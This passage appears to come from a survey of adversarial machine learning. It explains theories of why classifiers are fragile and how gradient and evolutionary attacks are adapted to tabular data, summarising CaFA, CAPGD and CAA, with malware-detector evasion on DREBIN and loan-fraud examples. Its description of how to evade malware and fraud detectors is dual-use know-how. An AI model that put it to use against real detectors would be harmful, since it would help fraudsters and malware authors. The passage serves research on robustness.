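Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity directly. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line through the input space passes from one linear region of a network to another. They reasoned that if the 2014 theory were right, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. But the line between them crossed many regions. In one comparison of ordinarily trained networks, the FGSM direction crossed a median of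 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a random direction.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the theory does not need a single region, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant from one region to the next, so they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was more than 250%, and they conclude that the theory's fundamental assumption is false.

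This is strong evidence against treating the loss as a flat plane, but an attack only needs the loss to keep rising in the direction it follows. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) at the original image and (3.5, −1.5) further along. The difference between them is 250% of the original gradient's length, yet the slope in the FGSM direction (1, 1) is 2 at both points. An average error for the whole gradient does not measure how often the slope in the attack direction stays steady while the gradient changes.

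Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, did follow the class scores along the attack, and found that a linear approximation predicted them very well for small perturbations. On MNIST, it also predicted the smallest ε that would fool the network, and was most accurate for the images that were easiest to fool. The two sets of results are compatible if networks are close to linear near an image and less so further away. Mądry and colleagues' comparison of FGSM with PGD also suggested this.

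Cubuk and colleagues nevertheless reject the linear theory as the main explanation. They point to the gap between a network's highest and second-highest class scores, because the attack succeeds when it closes this gap:

smallest successful ε ≈ gap / rate at which the attack closes it.

Many images have very small gaps. If gaps close to zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, the number of errors an attack adds should grow in proportion to ε. The errors added by FGSM and PGD did grow roughly this way, as ε to a power between 0.9 and 1.3, in models ranging from a linear classifier to large ImageNet networks. The ImageNet models made 10% to 25% more mistakes even when ε was only a fifth of one 8-bit brightness step.

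Cubuk and colleagues infer that neither depth nor high dimension is responsible. But the small gaps are in the formula's numerator, while the sum of many small contributions in the linear theory affects the denominator. For a linear classifier with two classes, the rate is mn, as in εmn. The image datasets they tested also have at least 784 features, so the experiments do not show what happens when there are only a few.

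### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed another explanation in their 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. A network trained only for accuracy learns to use these patterns, though people do not.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe the most surprising evidence for this view. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images so that a network gave them a chosen wrong label, and then trained a new network on those images with the wrong labels. For example, a picture of a dog might be perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat". The new network still classified clean images correctly, which suggests that the perturbations carried real information about the labels.

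This explanation is largely compatible with the linear theory, which explains how small changes add up, while fragile patterns explain why a network gives weight to features that people ignore. If the experiment is repeated with a two-class linear classifier and random new labels, the perturbation, ε sign(w) for one class and −ε sign(w) for the other, is the only thing in the images that predicts the new labels. A second linear classifier trained on these images and labels would learn weights roughly proportional to sign(w), a crude copy of the first classifier's weights, and would label many clean images correctly.

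The two explanations differ over what the network has learned. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work on natural data without capturing the concepts behind the labels. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the patterns are a real part of the data. But such patterns cannot be necessary for fragility in general, because Bubeck's random networks were fragile without having learned anything, and Cubuk and colleagues found nearly the same growth in errors in a network trained on randomly shuffled digit labels.

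### More concepts than dimensions

Researchers have recently looked for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store information. A layer may represent each concept, such as "wheel" or "fur", as a direction in the space of its activations. (Researchers call these concepts features, but they are not the features of the input.) In a plane, two perpendicular directions can represent two concepts without overlapping, but a third direction must overlap at least one of them. Representing more concepts than a layer has dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some of the directions to overlap.

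If concept i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, the network reads concept j as

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other concepts i.

Interference is the sum of the active concepts' contributions, and it is usually small because few concepts are active in any one image. An attacker can activate many concepts slightly, with signs chosen so that their contributions add up. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear theory, applied to concepts inside the network instead of pixels.

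Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 inputs into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When they made the inputs sparser, the networks stored more concepts per dimension and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of concepts per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image network, ResNet18, is weaker because nobody can count its concepts directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Its reconstructions were more accurate for robust versions of ResNet18, which they take as a sign of less superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they did not test other possible causes. It also cites Bereska and colleagues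 (2025), who estimated the number of concepts differently and found that it can rise as a network becomes more robust.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. They gave linear networks inputs that each counted as evidence for one class, and the correct label was the class with the most total evidence. The networks had to compress this evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes. The perturbations PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between class directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction).

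*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* measured how attacks on image networks affected classes other than the original and the target, and compared these effects with the overlaps between class directions. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the final representation was two dimensions wide, but only 0.16 when it was ten dimensions wide. Accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the width changed, so something other than overlap between class directions must make the wider networks vulnerable.

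### Why examples transfer between networks

The 2014 explanation of transfer is that networks trained on the same data all resemble a linear classifier trained on that data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and giving them to two shallower models, softmax regression (a linear classifier) and an RBF network. When softmax regression and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the RBF and maxout networks were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time.

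The difference between 84.6% and 54.3% supports the hypothesis, although some of the agreement probably reflects the digits themselves, since any model is more likely to mistake a distorted 4 for a 9 than for a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the shared mistakes. The hypothesis also doesn't readily explain why examples transferred so unevenly between linear classifiers and networks in Szegedy's experiments.

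Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks can fail to transfer between networks that have learned the same task. They trained pairs of small networks from different random starting weights, with seven classes compressed into two dimensions. When evidence for each class occurred independently, the networks arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes occurred in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. The rate rose to 98% when the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, because the networks then learned almost the same arrangement. The two arrangements could still differ by a rotation without preventing transfer, since the attack depends only on the angles between directions.

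This makes the 2014 explanation more precise. Networks learn similar weights when correlations in the data allow few alternatives. Natural images seem to have such correlations, since vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights also developed similar patterns of overlap between classes.

### Sufficient or necessary?

Linearity alone does not make a model vulnerable to adversarial examples. A linear model is vulnerable when its weights also respond to things that do not affect the right answer, as they did in the classifier that separated 3s from 7s. When Stevinson and colleagues gave their linear networks as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. These networks had learned the true rule, so any perturbation that changed the predicted class also changed the correct answer.

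Linearity isn't necessary for adversarial examples either. Tiny changes can also fool decision trees, which have no slopes, and PGD still fooled the sharply curved networks that catastrophic overfitting produced. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to be robust crossed up to five times fewer linear regions than ordinary ones. This contradicts the idea that robustness requires more nonlinearity, but is consistent with the formula εmn, because a linear model can be robust if its slopes, measured by m, are small.

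Linearity, small gaps between scores and superposition have each been proposed as the main cause of adversarial examples, but at most one of them can be. No experiment has yet measured how much each one contributes in an ordinary image network.

### What the theory predicts for a table with 20 columns

The linear theory implies that models with few inputs should be harder to attack. In a linear model with n independent columns, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and weights of equal magnitude m, the score has a standard deviation of m√n, because the columns' contributions partly cancel in ordinary rows. An attack that moves every column by ε in the most damaging direction shifts the score by εmn, which is ε√n standard deviations. This result doesn't depend on m, so it holds even if larger models have smaller weights.

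The table's last column gives the share of inputs whose label changes when ε is 0.05, assuming scores follow a normal distribution centred on the decision boundary.

| Features | ε needed to shift the score by one standard deviation | Labels changed at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 784 | 0.036 | 84% |
| 150,528 | 0.0026 | practically 100% |

An attacker must therefore change each column in a 20-column table about 87 times as much, relative to its spread, as each value in a colour photograph. Bubeck's theorems give the same 1/√n pattern, but they apply only when the number of inputs is large. A small table is still not safe, because some rows lie close to the boundary. Randomly moving each column up or down by 0.05 would change only about 1.6% of labels, whatever the number of columns.

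With independent columns, the score is most vulnerable when the weights are equal. If one column dominates the score, the attacker has to move that column by almost one standard deviation. Correlated columns can make the score much more vulnerable. Suppose two columns have a correlation of 0.99 and weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions nearly cancel in ordinary rows, so raising one column and lowering the other by 0.07 shifts the score by one standard deviation. If the two columns were independent, the same shift would take changes of 0.71.

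## What counts as a small change to a row of a table?

The calculation for a 20-column table assumed that an attacker can change the value in every column by the same small amount ε. In most real tables, an attacker cannot change some columns at all and can only switch others between a few values.

Suppose a 42-year-old applies to borrow $12,000 at an interest rate of 1% a month. The lender's model uses five columns: monthly income, loan term, monthly payment, home ownership and age. The applicant earns $4,000 a month, rents, and asks for a term of 36 months. The lender also offers 60 months. For an amount P, a monthly interest rate r and a term of n months, the payment is

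payment = Pr / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ),

which comes to $398.57. The model rejects the application, and the applicant wants to reverse the decision with a small change to the row.

Home ownership has no natural scale. Numbering the categories 1 for rent, 2 for mortgage and 3 for own would arbitrarily put a mortgage halfway between renting and owning. Most models therefore use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own entry and sets the entry for the applicant's category to 1 and the rest to 0. This applicant rents, so the entries are (1, 0, 0).

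The other columns have units, so ε = 1 could mean one dollar, one month or one year. Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes the units, but the choice of scale still matters. If the standard deviation is $2,000 for monthly income and 12 years for age, ε = 0.1 allows a change of $200 in income or 1.2 years in age. If the lender instead divides by the full range, and one customer earns $100,000 a month, the same ε allows a change of about $10,000 in income.

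The table shows one FGSM step with ε = 0.1 and each column scaled by its standard deviation (12 months for the term and $200 for the payment). The directions of change assume one possible set of gradient signs.

| Column | Original | After FGSM | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $4,000 | $4,200 | none, if the applicant can document it |
| Loan term | 36 months | 37.2 months | the lender offers only 36 or 60 |
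| Monthly payment | $398.57 | $378.57 | a 37.2-month loan would cost $387.88 a month |
| Home ownership (rent, mortgage, own) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | no such category exists |
| Age | 42 | 43.2 | the applicant cannot change it |

People can check by eye that an altered image still looks the same, but they don't check table rows that way. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether a change from $200 to $201 in a card transaction is imperceptible, and what a perceptible change would be. They also doubt that perceptibility matters, because a fraudster who gets a $2,000 transaction past a detector has succeeded even if the original attempt was for $200.

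### Feasible examples

A changed row is a feasible example if it still obeys the rules of the data. For the loan, there are four kinds of rule:

- **Type:** age is a whole number, and exactly one of the three ownership entries is 1.
- **Range:** the term is 36 or 60 months, and income is not negative.
- **Mutability:** age stays at 42, because the attacker has no means of changing it.
- **Relations between columns:** the payment equals the amount given by the loan formula.

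These rules leave the attacker far less freedom than the norms would. FGSM changed seven numbers, counting the three ownership entries. Under the rules, the applicant can vary only income continuously. They can also choose one of two terms, which determines the payment, and one of three ownership categories.

Which features can change depends on the attacker as well as the data. Kireev and colleagues assumed that an attacker could change 28 of the 33 features they used from a set of home-loan applications, but only three features in a set of card transactions. Relations between features can be hard to list in full, because some follow from what the columns mean and nobody has written them down. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing detector that uses the percentage of a web page's links that are empty and the percentage that lead to other sites. No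 web page could produce a row with 100% empty links and 20% external links, although each value is legal on its own.

Ignoring such rules can make a test of robustness meaningless. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) used a black-box attack designed for images on a tree ensemble that classifies network traffic. The attack changed the prediction for 81.8% of 1,000 rows, but it put values as high as 247,739 in entries that should be 0 or 1. When they required the attack to keep whole-number entries whole and categories valid, the figure fell to 42.9%.

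The AURORA tool gives an attack less credit when its rows are invalid or far from the originals, which lowered the unrestricted attack's figure from 81.8% to 0.12%. The lower figure is a weighted score, not a count of valid rows, because the formula gives even invalid rows some credit. AURORA does not check relations between columns.

Invalid rows can also make a model look safer than it is. After the adjustment, the tree ensemble scored 73 out of 100 for worst-case robustness against the image attacks. It scored 13 against attacks that kept to the data's types and categories.

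### Five ways to measure the change

Suppose the applicant can either claim an income of $7,600 instead of $4,000 or ask for 60 months instead of 36, which lowers the payment to $266.93. Suppose also that 1% of similar applicants earn at least $7,600 and that half of similar loans run for 60 months. The last row of the table uses these shares as a crude measure of how typical the applicant's new row would be.

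| Measure | Higher income | Longer term | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, columns changed | 1 | 2 | income |
| L∞, in standard deviations | 1.8 | 2.0 | income |
| L2, in standard deviations | 1.8 | 2.1 | income |
| Cost to the attacker | $3,600 | $0.10 | term |
| Share of similar applicants | 1% | 50% | term |

The false income is the smaller change under all three norms, although it is more expensive and produces a stranger row. The norms can also give different rankings. If the applicant claimed $9,000, the income change would be 2.5 standard deviations, so the longer term would be the smaller change under L2 and L∞, while the false income would still be smaller under L0.

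Norms work especially badly for categories. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, point out that switching a one-hot category always produces the same large L2 distance. Two entries change by 1, so the distance is √2, or about 1.41. For this applicant, switching from rent to mortgage would count as much as adding $2,828 to monthly income. An L2 budget must be at least 1.41 to allow any change of category, and a budget that large also allows very large changes to the numbers.

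Ben-Tov and colleagues combine L∞, measured in standard deviations, with L0, so that an attack changes few columns and none of them by much. They can compute this measure for any table without asking an expert how hard each column is to change. But it would also rank the false income as the smaller change, because it doesn't account for that difficulty.

Kireev and colleagues measure a change by what it costs the attacker instead of by distance. Their cost function c(x, x′) adds up the cost of each changed column. With this function, unlike a norm, raising a value can cost more than lowering it. The table follows their assumption that each additional dollar of income costs the attacker a dollar. The longer term costs $0.10, their figure for details that take negligible effort to change, such as the hour of the application. The order of the costs would be the same for an honest borrower who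 counted the longer term's additional interest, about $1,667 over the life of the loan.

In their card-fraud data, a new payment card costs $20, a new email domain $0.20 and a different device type $0.10. Changing both the email domain and the device type therefore costs $0.30, although L0 counts it as a larger change than replacing the card.

Like the spammer in Dalvi's model, the attacker weighs the cost against the gain g(x) from a successful attack, and goes ahead only if the profit reaches some minimum τ:

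g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

This gives each row its own budget, g(x) − τ. For loans, Kireev and colleagues set the gain equal to the amount borrowed. An applicant for $12,000 who wants a profit of at least $10,000 can spend $2,000, which is enough for the longer term but not for the false income. With the same τ, an applicant for $50,000 could spend $40,000. A single ε for all rows would give both applicants the same budget, even though the defender loses most on the largest loans.

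The weakness of this approach is that someone must supply the prices. Kireev and colleagues based some of theirs on darknet markets and others on hypothetical scenarios. They argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a model that resists a cheap attack also resists the same attack at a higher price. But they say their main limitation is that the defender must correctly estimate the attacker's objective, costs, budget and gains. They also assumed that the columns an attacker could change were independent, but the loan's term and payment have to change together.

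He et al. measure how small a change is by how well the changed row fits the distribution of the data. They found that FGSM turned rows of the Adult census dataset into visible outliers, which a lender or fraud team could detect. Their own method changes a row's compressed representation in a generative model, and it produced substantially fewer outliers than FGSM and PGD across six datasets. They report an in-distribution success rate, which counts only adversarial examples that are statistically indistinguishable from the original data.

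This measure catches suspicious rows that norms miss, but a typical row may still be infeasible. Changing the applicant's age from 42 to 38 would produce an ordinary row, but the applicant cannot make that change. Generative models also produce rows that break exact rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, cites research in which up to 99% of the rows from such models violated feasibility constraints.

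### Does the right answer have to stay the same?

An adversarial example is supposed to leave the right answer unchanged, but a change to a table row can have a small norm and still alter the right answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one column changes, but the applicant is now a greater risk, so a model that rejects the new application is probably right.

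Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement. They argue that if an attacker reaches the goal with a feasible row and within budget, the threat is real regardless of the new row's correct label. This makes sense for a bank that wants to limit its losses, but it counts some correct decisions as successful attacks. If the applicant really takes the 60-month loan, the monthly payment falls by a third and may become affordable, so approving the loan could be the right decision. If the applicant falsely claims to earn $7,600, the risk of default is the same as before and approval is a mistake. But a genuine pay rise would produce the same row as the false claim, so the bank can't tell from the row alone whether approval is correct.

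### Changing the row and changing the thing it describes

An attacker can rarely edit the row directly. An applicant has to produce a payslip, and a malware writer has to produce a working program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the rows, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. A function φ turns an object z into its row x = φ(z). The attacker has to find an object that produces the desired row, and for software there is usually no formula for doing this.

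Their example is DREBIN, a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps. Its features record whether an app contains particular components, such as permissions, web addresses and pieces of code. In the feature space, an attacker can make an app look harmless by changing a few zeros to ones. To make the same change in the problem space, the attacker has to add the components to the app, and the result has to meet four conditions:

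- The attacker must have a way of making the change automatically. Pierazzi and colleagues only add code, since removing it might disable the malware.
- The app must still do what it did before, which the attacker can check with a set of tests.
- The app must look plausible to a human analyst.
- The change must survive any cleaning that takes place before classification. An earlier attack added entries to the app's list of permissions, but a defender can detect and strip out permissions that the app never uses.

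Meeting these conditions changes other features too. A new function call needs valid parameters and may need supporting code, and each addition may switch on another feature. If the attacker wanted the row x + η, the finished app has the row x + η + s, where s is the change caused by these side effects. The attacker does not use the gradient to choose s, so it may help the attack or undo it, and the attacker generally cannot calculate it in advance.

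Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object is possible only if a feature-space attack exists within the constraints. A feature-space attack guarantees an attack on the real object if the attacker can turn every permitted change to the row into a valid change to the object, as with the pixels of a digital image. A feature-space attack on a table therefore shows that a model may be vulnerable, but not that anyone can exploit the weakness.

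Pierazzi and colleagues cut working pieces of code out of harmless Android apps and transplanted them into malware. They generated thousands of apps that evaded DREBIN and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. They consider a limit on the size of the change to the row less relevant here, because an attacker can add a lot of harmless code as long as the malware still works and looks ordinary.

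### How often published attacks respect these limits

Dyrmishi and colleagues examined 53 papers that proposed new attacks on tabular models, and recorded which practical limits each one took into account.

| Limit | Papers, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Feasibility in any form | 44 |
| Types and ranges | 38 |
| Mutability | 33 |
| Relations between columns | 28 |
| All three kinds of constraint | 13 |
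| Plausibility to a human observer | 11 |
| Preserving the correct label | 6 |

Most researchers in this field therefore know that rows must be feasible, but only a quarter of the papers covered all three of types and ranges, which features can change, and relations between features. Norms also remain popular, and 34 of the papers use one as an attack objective.

The review's counts are generous because a paper could qualify by considering a constraint in its design, even if its list of rules was incomplete. Of the 28 papers that dealt with relations between columns, 19 enforced them explicitly, and 13 relied at least partly on methods such as generative models to imitate them, which does not guarantee that the relations hold. The review also left out attacks that alter an object before feature extraction, so its figures do not measure how often researchers have carried an attack through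 to a working file or a real application.

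## How are gradient attacks adapted to categorical and constrained features?

A gradient gives the effect of a very small change, but many columns in a table cannot change by a small amount. For example, a column that records whether an app can use the camera is either 0 or 1. An attacker can still use the gradient to choose which columns to change, then make each change in full, such as from 0 to 1, and check that the new row satisfies the table's constraints.

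### Switching on one feature at a time

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues attacked neural networks that detect malicious Android apps. They trained the networks on the DREBIN collection, which contains 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps. Each app has 545,333 yes-or-no features, 62 of which are "yes" for the average malicious app.

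Let F₀(x) be the probability that the network gives to "harmless". Starting from a malicious app, the attack repeats four steps:

1. Compute the slope of F₀ with respect to every feature.
2. Among the features that the app lacks and the attacker may add, pick the one with the largest slope. Give up if no slope is positive.
3. Change that feature from 0 to 1.
4. Stop if the network now labels the app harmless, or if the attack has added 20 features. Otherwise start again with the new row.

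The attack recomputes the gradient after each change because switching a feature from 0 to 1 may move the row outside the range where the earlier gradient was accurate. For example, if two features are evidence for the same thing, adding one may leave the other with almost no effect.

To keep the malware working, Grosse and colleagues only added features, and only to the manifest, the file where an app declares its components and permissions. Adding a line there does not interfere with the code. They still had about 234,000 features to choose from.

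The attack fooled the networks on 35% to 84% of the malware they had previously detected, depending on the network's design and training. The paper's text gives 50% as the minimum, but three networks in its results fall below that. The attack added 10 to 18 features on average. A defender who strips out unused permissions would undo some of these additions, so the attack would probably succeed less often on real apps.

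When Grosse and colleagues trained networks on the manifest features alone, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. They had hoped that using fewer features would make a network harder to fool, but these networks no longer used any evidence from the code, the part of the app that the attack could not change.

### One step on the loan application

Adding a line to a manifest doesn't change the other features, but the columns of the loan application depend on each other. The applicant earns $4,000 a month, rents, and has asked for $12,000 over 36 months. The first step in the table is the same FGSM step as before, except that age now stays fixed. The attack then moves each column to the nearest valid value and recalculates the payment from the term.

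| Column | Original | Gradient step | Nearest valid value | Payment recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $4,000 | $4,200 | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| Loan term | 36 months | 37.2 months | 36 months | 36 months |
| Monthly payment | $398.57 | $378.57 | $378.57 | $398.57 |
| Home ownership (rent, mortgage, own) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Age | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

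The final row is valid, but rounding and repair have reversed every change except the extra $200 of income. The term would round up to 60 months only if the attack raised it from 36 to above 48, a change of more than one standard deviation and over ten times the budget. Repair would then recalculate the payment as $266.93, which would help the attacker because the gradient favoured a lower payment.

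An attack that takes many small steps and rounds after each one has the same problem, because each rounding returns the term and the ownership category to their original values. Attacks designed for tables need a way to keep track of the gradient's direction across steps.

### CaFA

Ben-Tov and colleagues' system, CaFA, mines rules from the training data, perturbs a row with a version of PGD called TabPGD, and then corrects the row if it breaks any of the rules.

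The mined rules are denial constraints, which list comparisons between two rows that cannot all be true at once. Suppose every loan in the training data is for $12,000 at the same interest rate. One denial constraint would be that no two rows have the same term but different payments. A stored loan with a term of 36 months and a payment of $398.57 then rules out the row with 36 months and $378.57. The mining program allows up to 1% violations, so one faulty record does not keep it from finding a useful rule.

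Checking a changed row against every rule and every stored row would take too long, so Ben-Tov and colleagues keep the 5,000 highest-ranked rules, each with one stored row for comparison. They tested the rules on bank marketing data, which is used to predict which clients will buy a product. They measured how many genuine rows obeyed all the rules, and how many rows failed the check after the researchers deliberately broke one of four known relations. One relation is that a client the bank has never contacted before cannot have a recorded outcome from an earlier campaign.

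| Rules | Genuine rows accepted | Broken rows caught |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 rules from an older mining method (Valiant's algorithm) | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million denial constraints | 14.4% | 100% |

The 5,000 rules are the best compromise, but they reject about one in eight genuine clients and miss a quarter of the broken rows. They also compare values only within the same column, so they cannot express a formula like the one for the loan payment.

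TabPGD starts from a random valid row within the budget and takes up to 100 steps. The budget is 1/30 of each numerical column's range, the difference between its highest and lowest possible values. The sign of the gradient sets the direction of each step, and the type of column determines what happens next:

- **Continuous numbers** move by the step.
- **Whole numbers** move by the step and then round to the nearest whole number.
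- **Categories** depend on a running total of the gradients from all the steps so far. TabPGD switches to the category with the largest total.

The running total solves the problem with home ownership. After one step, the nearest valid value to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) is still "rent", but TabPGD would switch to "own" if that entry had the largest gradient. Some networks convert each category into a learned list of numbers instead of one-hot entries. For these, Ben-Tov and colleagues move the list along the gradient and choose the category whose list is closest to the result.

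The 1/30 limit does not apply to categories, so what the attack can change can depend on how the table stores a column. For example, the loan's term ranges from 36 to 60 months. The attack can switch the term to 60 months freely if the table stores it as a category, but if the table stores it as a number, the attack can change it by only 0.8 months, which is never enough to reach 60.

CaFA can limit the number of changed columns by running TabPGD repeatedly. After each run, it freezes the column that contributed least to the attack, measured by the gradient multiplied by the size of the change. This removed up to half of the changes. Successful examples altered 15% to 30% of the columns on average, or roughly two to four columns in these small tables.

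In the last stage, a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, repairs the row. CaFA holds most columns fixed and lets the solver choose values for the rest, starting with the columns the rules constrain least. It searches for the smallest number of free columns that allows a repair, up to half of all columns. For the loan with a payment of $378.57, freeing the payment column would be enough. The solver does not use the classifier's output, so a repair can restore the correct label, though freeing few columns makes this less likely.

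### How often CaFA's examples are feasible

The feasible success rate is the share of rows that both fool the model and satisfy the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared CaFA with ordinary PGD on a phishing dataset with ten features, using rules from Valiant's algorithm to match earlier research.

| Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 77.7% | 87.6% |

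CaFA's success therefore depended more on choosing the right kind of step for each column than on the repair. But the rules from Valiant's algorithm detected few invalid rows in the bank data, so the 87.6% success rate was measured under lenient rules. With the stricter denial constraints, CaFA still had a higher feasible success rate on all three datasets than the other attacks tested.

They also tried the attacks on 11 real phishing pages, editing the web addresses and HTML by hand. The best versions of the attack worked on six of the pages (about 55%). Adding the mined rules worked no better than just changing as few columns as possible. The rules captured obvious relations, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the percentages of different kinds of links. Eleven pages are too few to give a precise success rate, but most studies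 of tabular attacks do not check their results on real objects.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) later used CaFA for the tabular tests in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* because it keeps the inputs valid. They concluded from experiments on images and tables that kernel machines, which predict from a new row's similarity to the training rows, are more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks.

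### Adding the rules to the loss

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, work with rules that people have written down, which can include arithmetic. Their attack turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows as the row departs from it. It then looks for a row that raises

J(θ, x, y) − the sum of the penalties.

In the loan example, the classifier's gradient pushes the payment down, while the penalty pushes it back towards the correct amount. The two can cancel out at a row that neither fools the model nor satisfies the constraints. An earlier attack of this type, constrained PGD (CPGD), shrank its steps on a fixed schedule and rarely succeeded.

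Constrained adaptive PGD, or CAPGD, makes four changes:

- **Adaptive steps.** The first step is twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the objective, or if its best value has stopped improving.
- **Repair.** If a rule says that a column equals some expression, the attack recalculates that column after every step. The loan's payment would always match its term.
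- **Two starting points.** The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget, in case every row near the original is invalid.
- **Momentum.** Each update combines the new step with part of the previous movement, which helps the attack keep going in a consistent direction.

The repair works only for rules that determine a column's value exactly. If a rule only limits the value, as when an applicant cannot have more open accounts than total accounts, the attack has to rely on the penalty.

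Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD on five kinds of neural network and four datasets. CPGD fooled the networks on 132 rows. CAPGD succeeded on all of those and on 6,597 others where every other gradient attack had failed. They counted an invalid row as a failed attack, so all these successes obey the written rules.

The attack was limited to an L2 distance of 0.5. Switching a one-hot feature from one category to another requires a distance of 1.41, so the attack can change numerical features but not categories, unless the encoding shrinks that distance.

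### Adding an evolutionary search

The fourth dataset, CTU, records network traffic from ordinary computers and from botnets, and has 360 rules. CAPGD did not make any of the five networks misclassify any additional rows, so all five would have looked completely robust if they had not been tested with another kind of attack.

MOEVA, an older attack, uses no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate rows, makes new ones by combining and randomly altering them, and selects the best for the next round. Selection has three objectives: to lower the probability of the correct label, stay close to the original row, and break few rules. MOEVA needs the model's probabilities but not its parameters, so it also works on decision trees.

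On CTU, MOEVA reduced the accuracy of TabNet, a network designed for tables, from 96.1% to 0.0%. It reduced VIME's accuracy from 95.1% to 40.8% and barely affected the other three networks. A larger distance budget made little difference. When the search ran for 1,000 rounds instead of 100, the accuracy of VIME and RLN, one of the other three, also fell to zero, so they had seemed more robust only because the shorter search ended too soon.

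The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then uses MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD fails. The two attacks are complementary. In one comparison, CAPGD alone succeeded on 477 rows and MOEVA alone on 953. CAA is also faster than MOEVA because CAPGD, the gradient attack, handles the easy rows. For one network on the phishing data, CAA took 17 seconds and MOEVA took 75.

### Nine models on three datasets

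*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) compares nine models under CAPGD and CAA, again with an L2 budget of 0.5. Five are the neural networks from the CAA experiments. Two are tree ensembles, random forest and XGBoost, which CAPGD cannot attack. The other two, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are foundation models trained in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables. They predict the label of a new row from labelled example rows, without further training.

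LCLD contains loan applications, URL contains phishing and legitimate web addresses, and WIDS contains intensive-care patient records. Each cell gives the percentage of rows classified correctly with no attack, under CAPGD and under CAA. The percentages cover only the class that Djilani and colleagues attacked, such as phishing addresses in URL.

| Model | LCLD (loans) | URL (phishing) | WIDS (hospital) |
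|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.1 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 11.5 / 10.6 | 77.5 / 62.1 / 60.9 |
| STG | 66.0 / 56.1 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 71.5 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 64.2 / 63.6 |
| TabNet | 67.5 / 7.3 / 0.3 | 93.4 / 17.9 / 9.1 | 79.7 / 7.9 / 5.5 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 / 36.9 / 5.6 | 93.6 / 9.4 / 8.3 | 75.5 / 47.5 / 46.0 |
| VIME | 67.1 / 3.6 / 2.8 | 92.5 / 54.4 / 47.1 | 72.3 / 50.7 / 50.3 |
| Random forest | 64.6 / – / 27.5 | 95.9 / – / 48.3 | 49.3 / – / 11.0 |
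| XGBoost | 67.9 / – / 10.3 | 97.4 / – / 16.3 | 80.4 / – / 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8 |
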